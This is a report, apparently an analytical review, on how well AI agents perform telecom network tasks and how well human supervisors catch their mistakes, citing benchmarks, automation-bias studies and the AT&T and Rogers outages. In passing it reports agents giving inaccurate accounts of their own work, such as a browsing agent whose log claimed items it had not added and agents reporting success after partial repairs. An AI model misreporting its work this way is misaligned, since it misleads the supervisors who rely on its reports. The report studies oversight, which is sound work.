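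A model that knows the standards isn't necessarily good at finding faults, so an operator that chose an agent by testing its knowledge could easily choose the wrong one. The same leaderboard has 100 cases in which a model must work out the cause of a 5G problem from logs. GPT-5.2 scored 75 per cent on these and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 57. The smaller GPT-5 mini scored lowest of nine models on the questions, with 52.2 per cent, but nearly matched Claude on the logs, with 55.

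Extra training on telecom material seems to help. Powell reports in *AT&T’s OTel 2.0 is now live* that by July 2026, the top three models on the GSMA's leaderboard were all adapted to the industry. The leader was a version of the open model Gemma 4 that AT&T had trained further on telecom text.

### Diagnosing faults

To diagnose a fault, an agent has to decide what to measure, then use the results to decide what to measure next. In *A Network Arena for Benchmarking AI Agents on Network Troubleshooting*, Wang, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) tested this in emulated networks, which run networking software on ordinary computers. They introduced faults such as broken links, wrong settings and overloaded servers, and ran each model twice on 150 incidents. GPT-5 noticed that something was wrong in 89 per cent of cases, located the faulty part in 68.7 per cent and identified the root cause in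 55.3 per cent.

GPT-5 located 97 per cent of link failures but only 58 per cent of problems in which traffic or programs competed for resources. In those cases it tended to give vague answers such as "transient congestion", even when the measurements indicated a more specific cause. It detected faults about as well in networks of around 100 devices as in networks of eleven, but it was worse at locating and explaining them in the larger networks.

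The 89 per cent figure calls for some caution because every incident apparently contained a fault, so a program that always reported a fault would have scored 100 per cent. *FaulT-Bench* (2026) makes a similar criticism of research on diagnostic agents. Developers test them on real faults with accurate reports, so nobody measures how often an agent reports a fault in a healthy network or accepts a customer's report that blames the wrong device. If an agent checked 10,000 healthy cells a day and reported a fault in 1 per cent of them, it would start 100 unnecessary repairs a day.

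*CTBench* (Yan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents with human experts. The team, mostly from the equipment maker Huawei, recorded the output of network devices from several suppliers and replayed it when agents requested it. The best combination, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, solved 47.6 per cent of 126 diagnosis tasks. The experts solved 81 per cent, taking 40 to 60 minutes on each task. The gap was much smaller on 108 tasks that involved tracing the route traffic takes, where the agent scored 88 per cent and the experts 96 per cent.

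An answer counted only if it named every faulty device, the affected part and the cause. No agent fully solved more than three of the 28 tasks in which someone had switched off one or more interfaces, which sounds like a simple fault. These tasks averaged more than two such interfaces, so an agent that stopped after finding one would have failed. A partly correct diagnosis is still useful to an engineer, but a closed loop acting on it could make only part of the repair and report success.

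GPT-5.5 also did much worse when it had to infer the fault from indirect signs. In Yan and colleagues' comparison of 19 tasks, it solved 14 with a command that revealed the fault directly and 7 without it. Faulty equipment often can't report its own condition, so the tasks without the command are probably closer to a real outage.

In 47 of its 60 correct diagnoses, the agent hadn't gathered the evidence that experts considered necessary. The test accepted only particular commands on particular devices, so some of the missing evidence may not have mattered much. It matters more if the agent then asks a supervisor to approve a repair, because the supervisor has less evidence to go on than the correct diagnosis suggests.

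### Writing a configuration

In the second round of the GSMA's tests, the best models scored below 30 out of 100 at turning a plain-language request into a structured configuration, as Powell reports in *GSMA Open-Telco LLM Benchmarks ranks frontier AI models for Telco AI*.

Repairing an existing configuration is also difficult. In *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair*, Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the settings of broken networks with 20 to 754 devices, along with a list of what no longer worked. The settings averaged 16,000 lines per network, and the faults usually affected fewer than 1% of those lines. The models had to propose replacement lines, and the team used the verifier Batfish to compute how traffic would then flow.

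GPT-5.2 did best, but it fully repaired only 25.5 per cent of the 231 networks, or about 59. Claude Opus 4.5 repaired 24.3 per cent. A repair counted only if it restored everything on the list without breaking anything else. GPT-5.2 restored more of the lost behaviour on average, so an operator that ranked the models only by how much they fixed would choose it, even though it also caused more new problems. New problems made up 8.6 per cent of all the problems, old and new, in its scenarios, compared with 3.5 per cent for Claude.

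The models in this test could not try out a repair and then correct it. Few engineers would work under that constraint on a network of several hundred devices.

### Making changes

*NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) let agents work more like engineers. In an emulated network of several routers, an agent had up to 20 turns to read the settings, apply commands, run diagnostics and fix its mistakes. Hidden tests then checked whether the network did what the task required. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed an average of 96.1 per cent of the tests per task, but it passed every test in only 85.2 per cent of 480 tasks, so about one network in seven still had something wrong with it.

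Liu and colleagues built their tasks from manuals, tutorials and laboratory exercises, which are tidier than 16,000 lines of settings with up to eight faults. Their agents could also test their work. Both differences probably raised the score, but the two studies can't show by how much. The higher score therefore doesn't establish that changing a network is easier than writing a configuration for one.

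When DeepSeek-V4-Pro declared a task complete, it was right about 96 per cent of the time. In 12 per cent of runs, it configured the network correctly but ran out of turns before declaring the task complete.

Its pass rate fell to 73.8 per cent when Liu and colleagues switched on extended reasoning. It sometimes sent several commands at once, received an error and gave up without changing anything. The same setting raised the pass rate of a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, from 23.3 to 42.1 per cent. Operators therefore need to repeat their tests whenever they change the model or its settings, even if the change looks like an improvement.

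The hidden tests covered what each task required and what it explicitly prohibited. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could pass them all and still cut off a part of the network not mentioned in the task.

The software between the agent and the network can matter as much as the model. *ANI-Gamut* (Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways for an agent to act on a network, keeping the model, task and network the same. The agent failed all six runs when it typed raw commands, but succeeded in all six, at roughly a tenth of the cost, when it filled in a structured request. Other software then turned the request into commands, checked the result and reversed the change if it failed. The paper also cites a test of OperAID in which an agent's success rate at repairing a 5G core rose from 11 to 61 per cent when it gained better tools for observing the network.

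Six runs is a very small sample, although a result of six to nil is unlikely to be chance. No agent damaged another customer's service, but Bracciale and colleagues credit this to how the network kept customers separate. The same agent might do real harm in a network with weaker separation between customers.

### Agents on real networks

Alibaba's BiAn, which has one of the best published results from a real network, does one of the narrowest jobs. It reads monitoring data and records of past incidents and tells engineers which device has probably failed. According to Wang, Cornacchia and colleagues, it was right in 95.5 per cent of 357 incidents at Alibaba Cloud. *Towards LLM-Based Failure Localization in Production-Scale Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a 9.2 per cent improvement in accuracy over a baseline method, based on 17 months of real cases. If both figures refer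 to the same incidents, the baseline was already right about 87 per cent of the time. BiAn's score therefore reflects a manageable task and a system built for one company's network, as well as a capable model.

Meta's Confucius does a wider range of work. *Intent-Driven Network Management with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of agents that plan a job as a flow chart without loops and carry it out with Meta's existing tools. Confucius can take part in changes once they pass its checks, but it doesn't send raw commands to devices. Its years in production suggest that engineers find it useful, but they don't show how often it makes errors. Meta and Alibaba evaluated their systems privately and released no test data, so outsiders can't compare the two. Protogeros and colleagues cite both as examples of assistants with a human in the loop.

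An agent for tuning radio links has much more freedom. A base station has to choose how densely to pack each block of data. Dense packing is faster but causes more errors, and the best choice changes within milliseconds. In *Leveraging AI Agents for Autonomous Networks*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built an agent that makes these choices in under ten milliseconds, too fast for a person to approve each one. Compared with the usual method, it raised download speeds by 4 per cent for ordinary broadband and cut the share of faulty blocks by 85 per cent for services that need very reliable connections.

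In this agent, a small neural network chooses how to pack a block, the one task it was trained for. The language model only translates a person's request, such as favouring reliability over speed, into weights for that network. Fixed rules check the small network's choice and can act without it if necessary. The results are good evidence for delegating a fast, narrow decision to specialised software under fixed limits, but they provide little evidence about whether a language model could safely make such decisions itself.

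Field results are also hard to repeat. *How Helpful is LLM Assistance in Network Operations?* (2026), a case study from a large temporary demonstration network, acknowledges this problem. The network no longer exists in the form the engineers used, so nobody can rerun the study with a newer model.

### Where the evidence runs out

Bilal and colleagues asked whether safeguards keep up as agents gain authority. They found 4,886 records, kept 185 and sorted them by the kind of claim each could support:

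| Kind of evidence | Records | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of language models or agents on network or IT operations | 28 | Claims about the task in the test |
| Studies of other operational tools, such as network verifiers | 95 | Claims that the tool works in a similar setting |
| Research from other fields | 53 | Ideas to try in networks |
| Standards and official guidance | 9 | Claims about what operators should do, but not about whether it works |

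This grading keeps readers from treating evidence that a verifier catches bad routes as evidence that an agent will use the verifier properly or respond sensibly when a change fails.

Only 13 of the 28 direct tests evaluated an operational system. Eight of those systems could only read data and run diagnostics, and six of the eight were connected to production networks or services. The other five could propose changes or carry out limited ones, but researchers had tested four of them only in controlled settings. None of the 13 had gone through a complete test in which an agent proposed a change, independent software checked it, and the system applied it and then rolled it back. Bilal and colleagues call this a "capability–assurance gap". The evidence is comparatively strong for reading and diagnosis, and weakens as agents come closer to changing the network.

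Thirteen systems are too few for precise conclusions, and the team didn't have two people classify each record independently. Companies may also have tested systems without publishing the results, so the gap is in the public evidence. An operator with good internal records might reasonably delegate more than the published studies justify. Bracciale and colleagues' experiment, published just after the survey's cut-off in August 2026, does connect an agent to validation and rollback, but only in a few runs on an emulated network.

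*WirelessOpsAgent* (2026) points out that existing benchmarks don't keep a proposed action the same while changing the observations that support it. They therefore can't show whether an agent would drop a repair that was right when planned but is no longer needed.

### What an average leaves out

Suppose two agents each complete 90 per cent of repairs. One always fails on equipment from a particular supplier. The other fails on one in ten repairs, whatever the equipment, and nobody can tell in advance which ones. The first agent is much easier to delegate to, because the operator can send repairs on that supplier's equipment to engineers and let the agent handle the rest.

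To measure how consistently an agent performs a task, researchers have to give it the same task repeatedly. *NetAgentBench* (2026) describes a test system that behaves identically every time, so any difference between runs must come from the agent. Many published scores don't measure this consistency. Yan and colleagues gave each agent one attempt at each task, so their margins of error describe differences between tasks, not between attempts.

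An agent can also make the same error at many sites at once. Suppose an operator uses one agent to update 1,000 base stations, with a 1 per cent chance of failure at each. If the failures are independent, about ten stations will fail, and engineers can repair them. If every failure comes from the same misunderstanding, there is a 99 per cent chance that nothing goes wrong and a 1 per cent chance that all 1,000 stations fail. The average is ten failures in both cases, but only the second could leave a city without service. Copies of one model with the same instructions would probably fail together more often than a thousand separate engineers would.

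Rare damage is difficult to measure. Bracciale and colleagues recommend planning tests with the "rule of three": if an agent completes n runs without causing damage, testers can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate of damage is below about 3/n. Each of their own experiments included at most 20 runs per interface, and 20 clean runs are compatible with damage in 15 per cent of cases. To show a rate below one in 1,000, an operator would need about 3,000 clean runs.

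Even 3,000 runs would cover only the kinds of fault included in the test. Yan and colleagues started with 359 candidate tasks and kept 234, discarding any that their experts disagreed about, such as on the answer or whether the task was solvable. This makes the scoring fairer but removes ambiguous faults, which are among those an operator would most want an agent to pass to a person.

### Twenty steps at 99 per cent

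High success on single steps can still produce an unreliable repair. Suppose a repair takes 20 steps and an agent gets each one right 99 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance that the whole repair succeeds is:

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

Nearly one repair in five fails. Now suppose software checks each step, catches 90 per cent of errors and never raises a false alarm. When it catches an error, the agent tries the step once more, again with a 99 per cent chance of success. The chance of getting a step right becomes:

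0.99 + (0.01 × 0.9 × 0.99) = 0.99891

Over 20 steps, that gives a success rate of about 98 per cent. The improvement depends heavily on the quality of the check and on whether a second attempt is really different from the first. The table assumes that the agent stops and calls an engineer if the check catches a second error on the same step, and it classifies each repair by its first uncorrected error:

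| Arrangement | Repair succeeds | Agent stops and calls an engineer | Error goes unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 81.8% | 0% | 18.2% |
| Check catches half of errors, one retry | 90.4% | Under 0.1% | 9.6% |
| Check catches 90% of errors, one retry | 97.8% | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Check catches 90% of errors, but the agent repeats its mistake | 81.8% | 16.4% | 1.8% |

In the last row, the agent misunderstands the task the same way both times, so the retry doesn't help. The check is still worth having because it exposes most of the hidden failures.

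Retrying also assumes that the failed attempt left the network unchanged. An agent can safely repeat a command that reads a setting, but retrying a half-finished database conversion may make things worse. Structured requests like those Bracciale and colleagues tested help because the software undoes a failed change before the agent tries again.

Real agents already do some of this checking. In Liu and colleagues' tests, more than half of the DeepSeek models' actions were validation, so the 85 per cent pass rate includes many corrected mistakes. Adding a check that repeats the agent's own is therefore unlikely to produce the full gain in the table. A check that uses different data or a different method is more likely to catch what the agent missed.

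An agent that repeats its mistakes would call an engineer during about one repair in six. The engineer would then have to take over a half-finished repair and start from a diagnosis that may be wrong.

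## How well do people supervise automation?

Supervisors miss many of an automated system's mistakes, especially when the system is usually right and its work looks finished. Researchers have found this among programmers, doctors and pilots, though the size of the effect varies a lot between studies. Few researchers have studied it in networks, so an operator can't assume that a supervisor's approval makes a change safe.

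### Calibrated trust

People can trust automation too much or too little. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, gives examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty didn't step in when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, workers rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit.

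Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. People who overtrust a system rely on it beyond its abilities, and people who distrust it ignore it or switch it off even though it works. In a network operations center (NOC), engineers who overtrust the automation let bad changes through, while those who distrust it keep customers waiting as they repeat a correct diagnosis.

An operator can measure an agent's own calibration by comparing its stated confidence with its results. Suppose an agent states 90 per cent confidence in each of 200 proposals, and 150 turn out to be right. The agent is overconfident by 15 percentage points:

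90% − (150 ÷ 200) = 90% − 75% = 15 points

The average can hide larger errors. Suppose half of the proposals were repairs to base stations, of which 95 were right, and half were changes to the core, of which 55 were right. The agent was then slightly underconfident about base stations but overconfident by 35 points about the core. A supervisor should trust it much more to repair base stations than to change the core, a distinction Lee and See call functional specificity.

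The supervisor's calibration is separate from the agent's. A supervisor who believes the stated 90 per cent expects 180 of the 200 proposals to be good when only 150 are, and so overtrusts the agent by 15 percentage points. Another, who has learned to discount the agent's scores, may correctly expect 150 and so be well calibrated even though the agent isn't. Correcting the scores won't help if the supervisor ignores them and approves all 200 proposals, including the 50 bad ones.

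A well-calibrated score can also be uninformative. If the agent gave every proposal a score of 75, its average would be exactly right, but the scores wouldn't help the supervisor decide which 50 to reject.

Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour, because workload and other pressures can make people rely on automation more or less than they trust it. A supervisor with forty proposals waiting may approve one without trusting the agent that made it. Operators therefore need records of what supervisors do as well as what they think of the agent.

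### Confidence without evidence

Few operators seem to have good evidence that their AI is trustworthy. TM Forum (2026), working with IBM's Institute for Business Value, surveyed 130 decision-makers at 130 operators. It reports that 72 per cent believe their AI is trustworthy, but only 14 per cent can produce evidence of it.

Published versions of these figures differ. Newman's *Why trust and assurance are key to AI success* explains that about one in five of the confident operators has evidence that outsiders could review, which is 14 per cent of all operators, or about 18 of them. Developing Telecoms' *TM Forum* (2026), which covers the speech that presented the survey, instead gives 18 per cent and refers to "enterprises", without explaining the difference. Someone may have mistaken the number of operators for a percentage, but that is only a guess, and the 14 per cent in TM Forum's own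 accounts is the safer figure. The 72 per cent in TM Forum's *77% of CSPs see commercial opportunity in sovereign AI* (2026) is unrelated and refers to the share of operators that are investing in or exploring AI under national control.

The survey covers AI across the whole company, and operators assessed themselves. About 58 per cent of them were confident in their AI but had no evidence that an outsider could check. Their AI may still be reliable, but they can't show that their trust matches how reliable it is. Guy Lupo of TM Forum told TelecomTV's *Autonomous networks are one thing* that many operators have policies for responsible AI but lack the measurements to show whether they follow them.

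### What automation leaves to people

Even a supervisor with well-calibrated trust may be unable to oversee automation effectively. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to people. People then have to monitor the system and take over when it fails, and automation makes them worse at both.

An engineer who takes over from automation needs skills that fade without practice and knowledge that is harder to recall when seldom used. Yet engineers usually take over because something unusual has happened, when the work demands more skill than average. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated plants of the time depended on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations wouldn't have. A NOC could have the same problem when engineers who learned by tracing faults retire and leave colleagues who have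 only reviewed an agent's diagnoses.

The engineer also needs situation awareness, a current understanding of what the system is doing and what is likely to happen next. This takes time to build. Bainbridge describes plant operators who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process. An engineer who inherits an agent's half-finished repair during an outage doesn't have that time.

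Even highly motivated people lose attention after about half an hour of watching a display on which little happens. Bainbridge concluded that alarms have to do the monitoring, which raises the question of who notices when the alarms fail. Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If an antenna gradually weakens, a control loop may keep moving its phones to neighbouring cells, and nobody sees a problem until those cells are full too.

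A supervisor can't fully check the software's decisions, because it takes more factors into account and works faster than a person. The supervisor can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

Bainbridge argued mainly from industrial plants and didn't measure how quickly a network engineer's skills would fade. Bainbridge also made an exception for people who deal with frequent alarms, since they get plenty of practice. Supervisors of the most reliable systems get the least practice, so Bainbridge expected them to need the most training.

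### When the advice is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it adequately. It can lead to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine didn't report it, such as an outage that triggers no alarm. It can also lead to commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, for example by approving a rollback when the measurements point to a broken cable.

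Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, tested people on a simulated flight. They gave half of their 80 student volunteers an automated aid, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000). The aid was very reliable but not perfect, and the students without it did better. A related study, *Automation*, found that an aid modestly improved performance on events where it worked properly. Whether an aid helps overall therefore depends partly on how often it fails, and experiments usually include more failures than a good system would produce in service.

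Experts make these errors too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong:

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
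|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Part of each fall may come from losing useful help, because the comparison is with correct advice, not with working alone. Even so, the most experienced radiologists got more than half of these cases wrong.

Other medical studies report lower rates. According to *Black Box Warning*, clinicians in one study accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a study in which clinicians abandoned their own correct decision for wrong computer advice in 6 per cent of cases. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found automation bias in about 7 per cent of cases in a pathology study. Time pressure didn't make the bias more frequent but seemed to make it more severe.

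The studies count different things, so their figures aren't directly comparable. The 6 per cent, for example, covers only people who reached the right answer and then gave it up, which is a stricter test than counting people who accept a wrong suggestion they see from the start.

Motivation also matters. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) includes nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Several of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task, and the evidence was much weaker among experts doing work like their own. Network engineers might therefore do better than most study participants, but they may still avoid extra work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI and were less likely to correct a wrong one if doing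 so took more effort. A review screen that requires one click to approve but a written reason to reject could have the same effect on supervisors.

### Reviewing an AI agent's work

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied 36 people who each supervised a coding agent on six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an error that the automatic checks caught in two, and had an error that they missed in two. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

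Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent errors, or 39 per cent. For 34 of the 43 errors they missed, they rated their confidence in the final code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was nearly as high when they missed an error as when they fixed one, so asking supervisors how sure they are probably won't identify bad approvals.

Beginners in Python fixed 17 per cent of the silent errors, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the pattern supports Bainbridge's argument. Reviewers need to be good at the work itself, and they may lose that ability if an agent does all of it.

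Silent errors are the most relevant to networks, because supervisors normally see a proposal only after it has passed automatic checks. Suppose a supervisor catches 90 per cent of obvious errors and 20 per cent of subtle ones. If 90 of 100 bad proposals are obvious, the supervisor catches 83. If software removes those 90 first, the same supervisor catches only two of the remaining ten. Eight bad proposals get through instead of 17, so the network is safer, but the supervisor contributes very little.

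People also make mistakes when they rely on an agent's account of its own work. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 people use an agent that browses the web. Of 31 attempts at three tasks, 16 ended with a wrong result. One person ordering food read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, although the cart contained only two. A network supervisor could make the same mistake by trusting an agent's report of a repair without checking the device.

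None of these experiments took place in a NOC, and published measurements of how often network supervisors catch an agent's mistakes are hard to find. The available evidence is mostly opinion and experience. Redick, a specialist in incident management, recalls in *Human Factors in the Age of AI Ops* (2026) that teams lost valuable minutes to false positives during outages. TeckNexus' *When AI Agents Diagnose and a Human Just Signs Off* argues that engineers check less carefully after an agent has been right for months, which is plausible, but it offers no data. Cui and colleagues list automation bias as an open question for their approval process. NOC staff's training and knowledge of their network should help them, but they also review proposals on night shifts and during outages, conditions that laboratory studies rarely reproduce.

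### Hits and false rejections

An operator can use two numbers to measure how well its supervisors perform. The hit rate is the share of bad proposals that a supervisor catches, and the false rejection rate is the share of good proposals that a supervisor rejects.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 proposals are bad, and a supervisor has a hit rate of 50 per cent and a false rejection rate of 2 per cent:

Bad proposals caught: 10 × 0.50 = 5

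Good proposals rejected: 990 × 0.02 ≈ 20

The supervisor halves the number of bad changes that reach the network, but four out of five rejections are mistakes. That may still be worthwhile if a bad change does more than about four times as much harm as a good one turned down, leaving aside the cost of the supervisor's time. The table compares this supervisor with three others:

| Supervisor | Hit rate | False rejection rate | Bad proposals caught | Good proposals rejected | Correct decisions |
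|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 99.0% |
| Reviews fairly carefully | 50% | 2% | 5 | 20 | 97.5% |
| Is very suspicious | 80% | 20% | 8 | 198 | 80.0% |
| Rejects 2.5% at random | 2.5% | 2.5% | Usually none | 25 | 96.6% |

The supervisor who approves every proposal makes the highest share of correct decisions but blocks no bad ones, so overall accuracy is a poor way to judge review when most proposals are good. The example also shows how a person can make a good system less accurate. In a meta-analysis of 106 experiments cited by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people working with AI did worse on average than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

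Operators will find it hard to measure from ordinary work how often supervisors catch bad proposals and how often they reject good ones. A rejected proposal never runs, so nobody finds out whether it would have worked, and an approved mistake may stay hidden for months. Other engineers would have to re-examine a sample of both rejected and approved proposals. Bad proposals are also rare, so the sample may contain too few for a precise estimate. If a supervisor catches five out of ten, the true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 81 per cent.

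### Fewer reviews and better evidence

The simplest remedy is to ask supervisors to review less. *A Tutorial on Cognitive Biases in Agentic AI-Driven 6G Autonomous Networks* (2025) suggests checking a recommendation only when the check should prevent more loss than it costs. Suppose software selects the 100 it rates riskiest of the 1,000 proposals, including eight of the ten bad ones. With more time for each, the supervisor might catch 75 per cent of those eight, or six, and reject only about two good proposals, compared with catching five and rejecting 20 when reviewing all 1,000. But if the selection includes only four of the bad proposals, the supervisor catches three, and the operator would have done better to review everything.

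The choice of which proposals to review closely therefore matters a great deal. TeckNexus suggests selecting those with low confidence scores, provided the scores are reliable. The agent that was overconfident by 35 points about the core would have sent its worst proposals for quick approval. Blast radius and the results of independent checks are safer criteria because they don't depend on the agent's own confidence scores.

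Cui and colleagues consider confidence scores insufficient for judging a proposal. They want supervisors to see where the data came from, how old it is, which checks the proposal passed and which services it could affect.

However, more information doesn't automatically lead to better decisions. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three ways of summarising an agent's work. People found the most errors with a display that compared the answer with the task's requirements, and the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's steps. People often justified accepting a wrong answer by saying the agent had followed a reasonable process. The team then built a display listing the requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 people who tested it found errors faster but weren't meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed an error. A study this small could easily miss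 a moderate benefit, but these results give no reason to approve more changes just because the display is clearer.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns of anchoring bias, in which people are more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its decision before forming their own. For risky changes, the screen could show the measurements first and the agent's diagnosis only after the supervisor has recorded a view. This takes longer, so it suits a few important reviews better than a long queue.

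### Testing the reviewers

An operator can measure supervisors' hit rate by adding proposals with known errors to the queue. The software has to block these proposals from the live network even if a supervisor approves them. If supervisors caught 50 of 100 test errors, that would put the true hit rate between about 40 and 60 per cent, a much narrower range than ten real errors would give. The tests should include subtle errors that pass the automatic checks, or the result will overstate the hit rate.

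Tests may also improve performance, though the evidence is limited. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants saw the results of their first three tasks before starting the next three, and the share of silent errors they fixed rose from 28 to 51 per cent. Practice could explain some of the rise. The effect of seeing a single obvious failure may fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came right after an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

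Test errors also have drawbacks. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a computer's failures to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting it. Supervisors who know that some errors are tests might not blame the agent, but the operator would have to check. Adding 100 errors to 1,000 proposals would also make bad ones ten times as common, so people may be more alert than on an ordinary night. Spreading a few tests over several months would give a more realistic result but take longer.

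Approval rates are easier to collect. TeckNexus recommends investigating if they approach 100 per cent or if approvals become almost instant. In the example with ten bad proposals, though, a perfect supervisor would approve 99 per cent. The careful supervisor and the one who rejects proposals at random both approve 97.5 per cent, so an operator couldn't distinguish them by approval rate. A sudden change in the rate is still worth investigating, as is an approval made in less time than it takes to read the proposal.

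Counting clicks wouldn't help much either. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people who fixed silent errors spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. They also took nearly twice as long on the task, although they presumably spent some of that time on the repair.

Some obvious remedies have done poorly in experiments. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in a later study that two-person crews were as likely as individuals to miss problems that the automation didn't report and to follow its wrong advice. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but no less likely to miss unreported problems. An operator that adds a second approver should therefore have that person work separately, preferably from different data.

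Telling people that they are accountable may not help either. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tried this with pilots of highly automated aircraft and found no significant effect, although pilots who already felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors. Some pilots also remembered seeing information that was never there, so after an incident a network operator should rely on records of what supervisors opened rather than on what they recall.

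### Practice without the agent

Engineers need practice to keep the skills they rely on when an agent fails, and better review screens won't provide it. Bainbridge suggested that people control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or use a simulator if that isn't practical. In a NOC, each engineer could regularly diagnose a real fault without seeing the agent's answer, on a part of the network where a delay would do little harm. TeckNexus recommends similar blind diagnoses to check the agent, so the exercise could also show where engineers and the agent disagree.

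Engineers need a simulator to practise handling rare and dangerous faults, and a network digital twin could serve as one. Nobody can simulate a fault they haven't thought of, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies instead of fixed responses. For example, an exercise might present engineers with misleading alarms, an unavailable agent and a half-finished repair, and require them to establish the state of each device before changing anything.

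Drills also show skill loss while the agent is still working. If a team that once took an hour to trace a routing fault now takes four, the operator can schedule more practice or hire more engineers before it needs them in an outage.

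## What have outages shown about automation and human review?

Human review would probably have prevented one of six large outages between 2021 and 2026, and might have prevented a second. In two others, engineers reviewed the change and let it go ahead. An approver might well have missed the triggers of the remaining two, which were a maintenance command that software failed to block in one and a clash between two copies of a program in the other.

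Four of the six outages hit the telecom operators Rogers in Canada, AT&T in the United States, and Optus and Telstra in Australia. The other two hit Facebook and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Both run huge, heavily automated networks, and telecom operators increasingly run core functions in clouds like AWS.

### Changes that skipped review

At 2:42 a.m. on 22 February 2024, AT&T's mobile division added a misconfigured piece of equipment to its live network. A nationwide outage began three minutes later, according to Fierce Network's *FCC says this is what caused AT&T's big outage in February*. The error spread to other equipment, and an automatic safeguard disconnected customers' devices to contain it. More than 125 million registered devices lost service across all 50 states, according to NPR's *Verizon just had a big outage. Here's what we know* (2026). The outage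 blocked 92 million calls, about 25,000 of them to emergency services.

AT&T's procedures required a second engineer to review the configuration, and nobody did. The FCC, the US communications regulator, also found inadequate testing in the laboratory and after installation. Urgent Communications' *FCC report outlines cause of AT&T’s February outage, impact on FirstNet* concludes from the findings that the equipment would almost certainly not have gone live if AT&T had followed its rules. That may be a little too confident, since reviewers miss errors too, but of the six cases, this one most clearly supports an approval gate. AT&T has since built one. According to Broadband Breakfast's *February AT&T Outage Blocked 92 Million Calls FCC Says*, maintenance can no longer start until someone confirms that the required reviews are complete. The gate does not ensure that reviewers look carefully.

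Rogers also had a review step, but software let a damaging change bypass it. In July 2022, during the sixth of seven phases of an upgrade to its core network, staff tidying up router settings deleted a filter that limited how much routing information some routers passed on. The information flooded the core routers, which crashed within minutes. Rogers carried mobile, home internet and business traffic over the same core, so more than 12 million customers lost service, including emergency calls, for about 26 hours.

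Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent study published by the Canadian regulator, explains why nobody stopped the deletion. Rogers first rated the whole upgrade as high risk. After the earlier phases went well, its risk-assessment algorithm downgraded phase six to low risk. Staff therefore didn't have to seek higher approval, examine the change more closely or test it in a laboratory.

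Five successes were weak evidence that the sixth phase was safe. Even if all the phases had carried the same risk, five clean results would be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate as high as 45 per cent:

1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.45

The phases also involved different work, so success in one was weak evidence that deleting a filter in another was safe. An operator that uses software to choose which changes people review has to test that software as carefully as it tests the reviewers. It could also exempt some changes from scoring. Xona Partners note that industry practice is to closely scrutinize and lab-test any change to a filter of this kind, even if earlier changes succeeded.

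A simple limit might have prevented the Rogers outage even without a review. Xona Partners found that the core routers would have kept working if Rogers had capped the amount of routing information they accepted. Rogers has since added such safeguards, along with a new risk algorithm.

### Changes that passed review

Optus's outage in September 2025 started with a firewall upgrade in South Australia, which its contractor, Nokia, carried out. As a precaution, an Optus engineer decided to isolate the equipment before the upgrade, which meant shutting a gateway that carried calls. Isolation is safe only if engineers first divert the traffic, and the instructions to Nokia didn't clearly ask for that. Nokia then chose a 2022 procedure that left out the diversion, although its staff had used a newer procedure at the same site weeks earlier.

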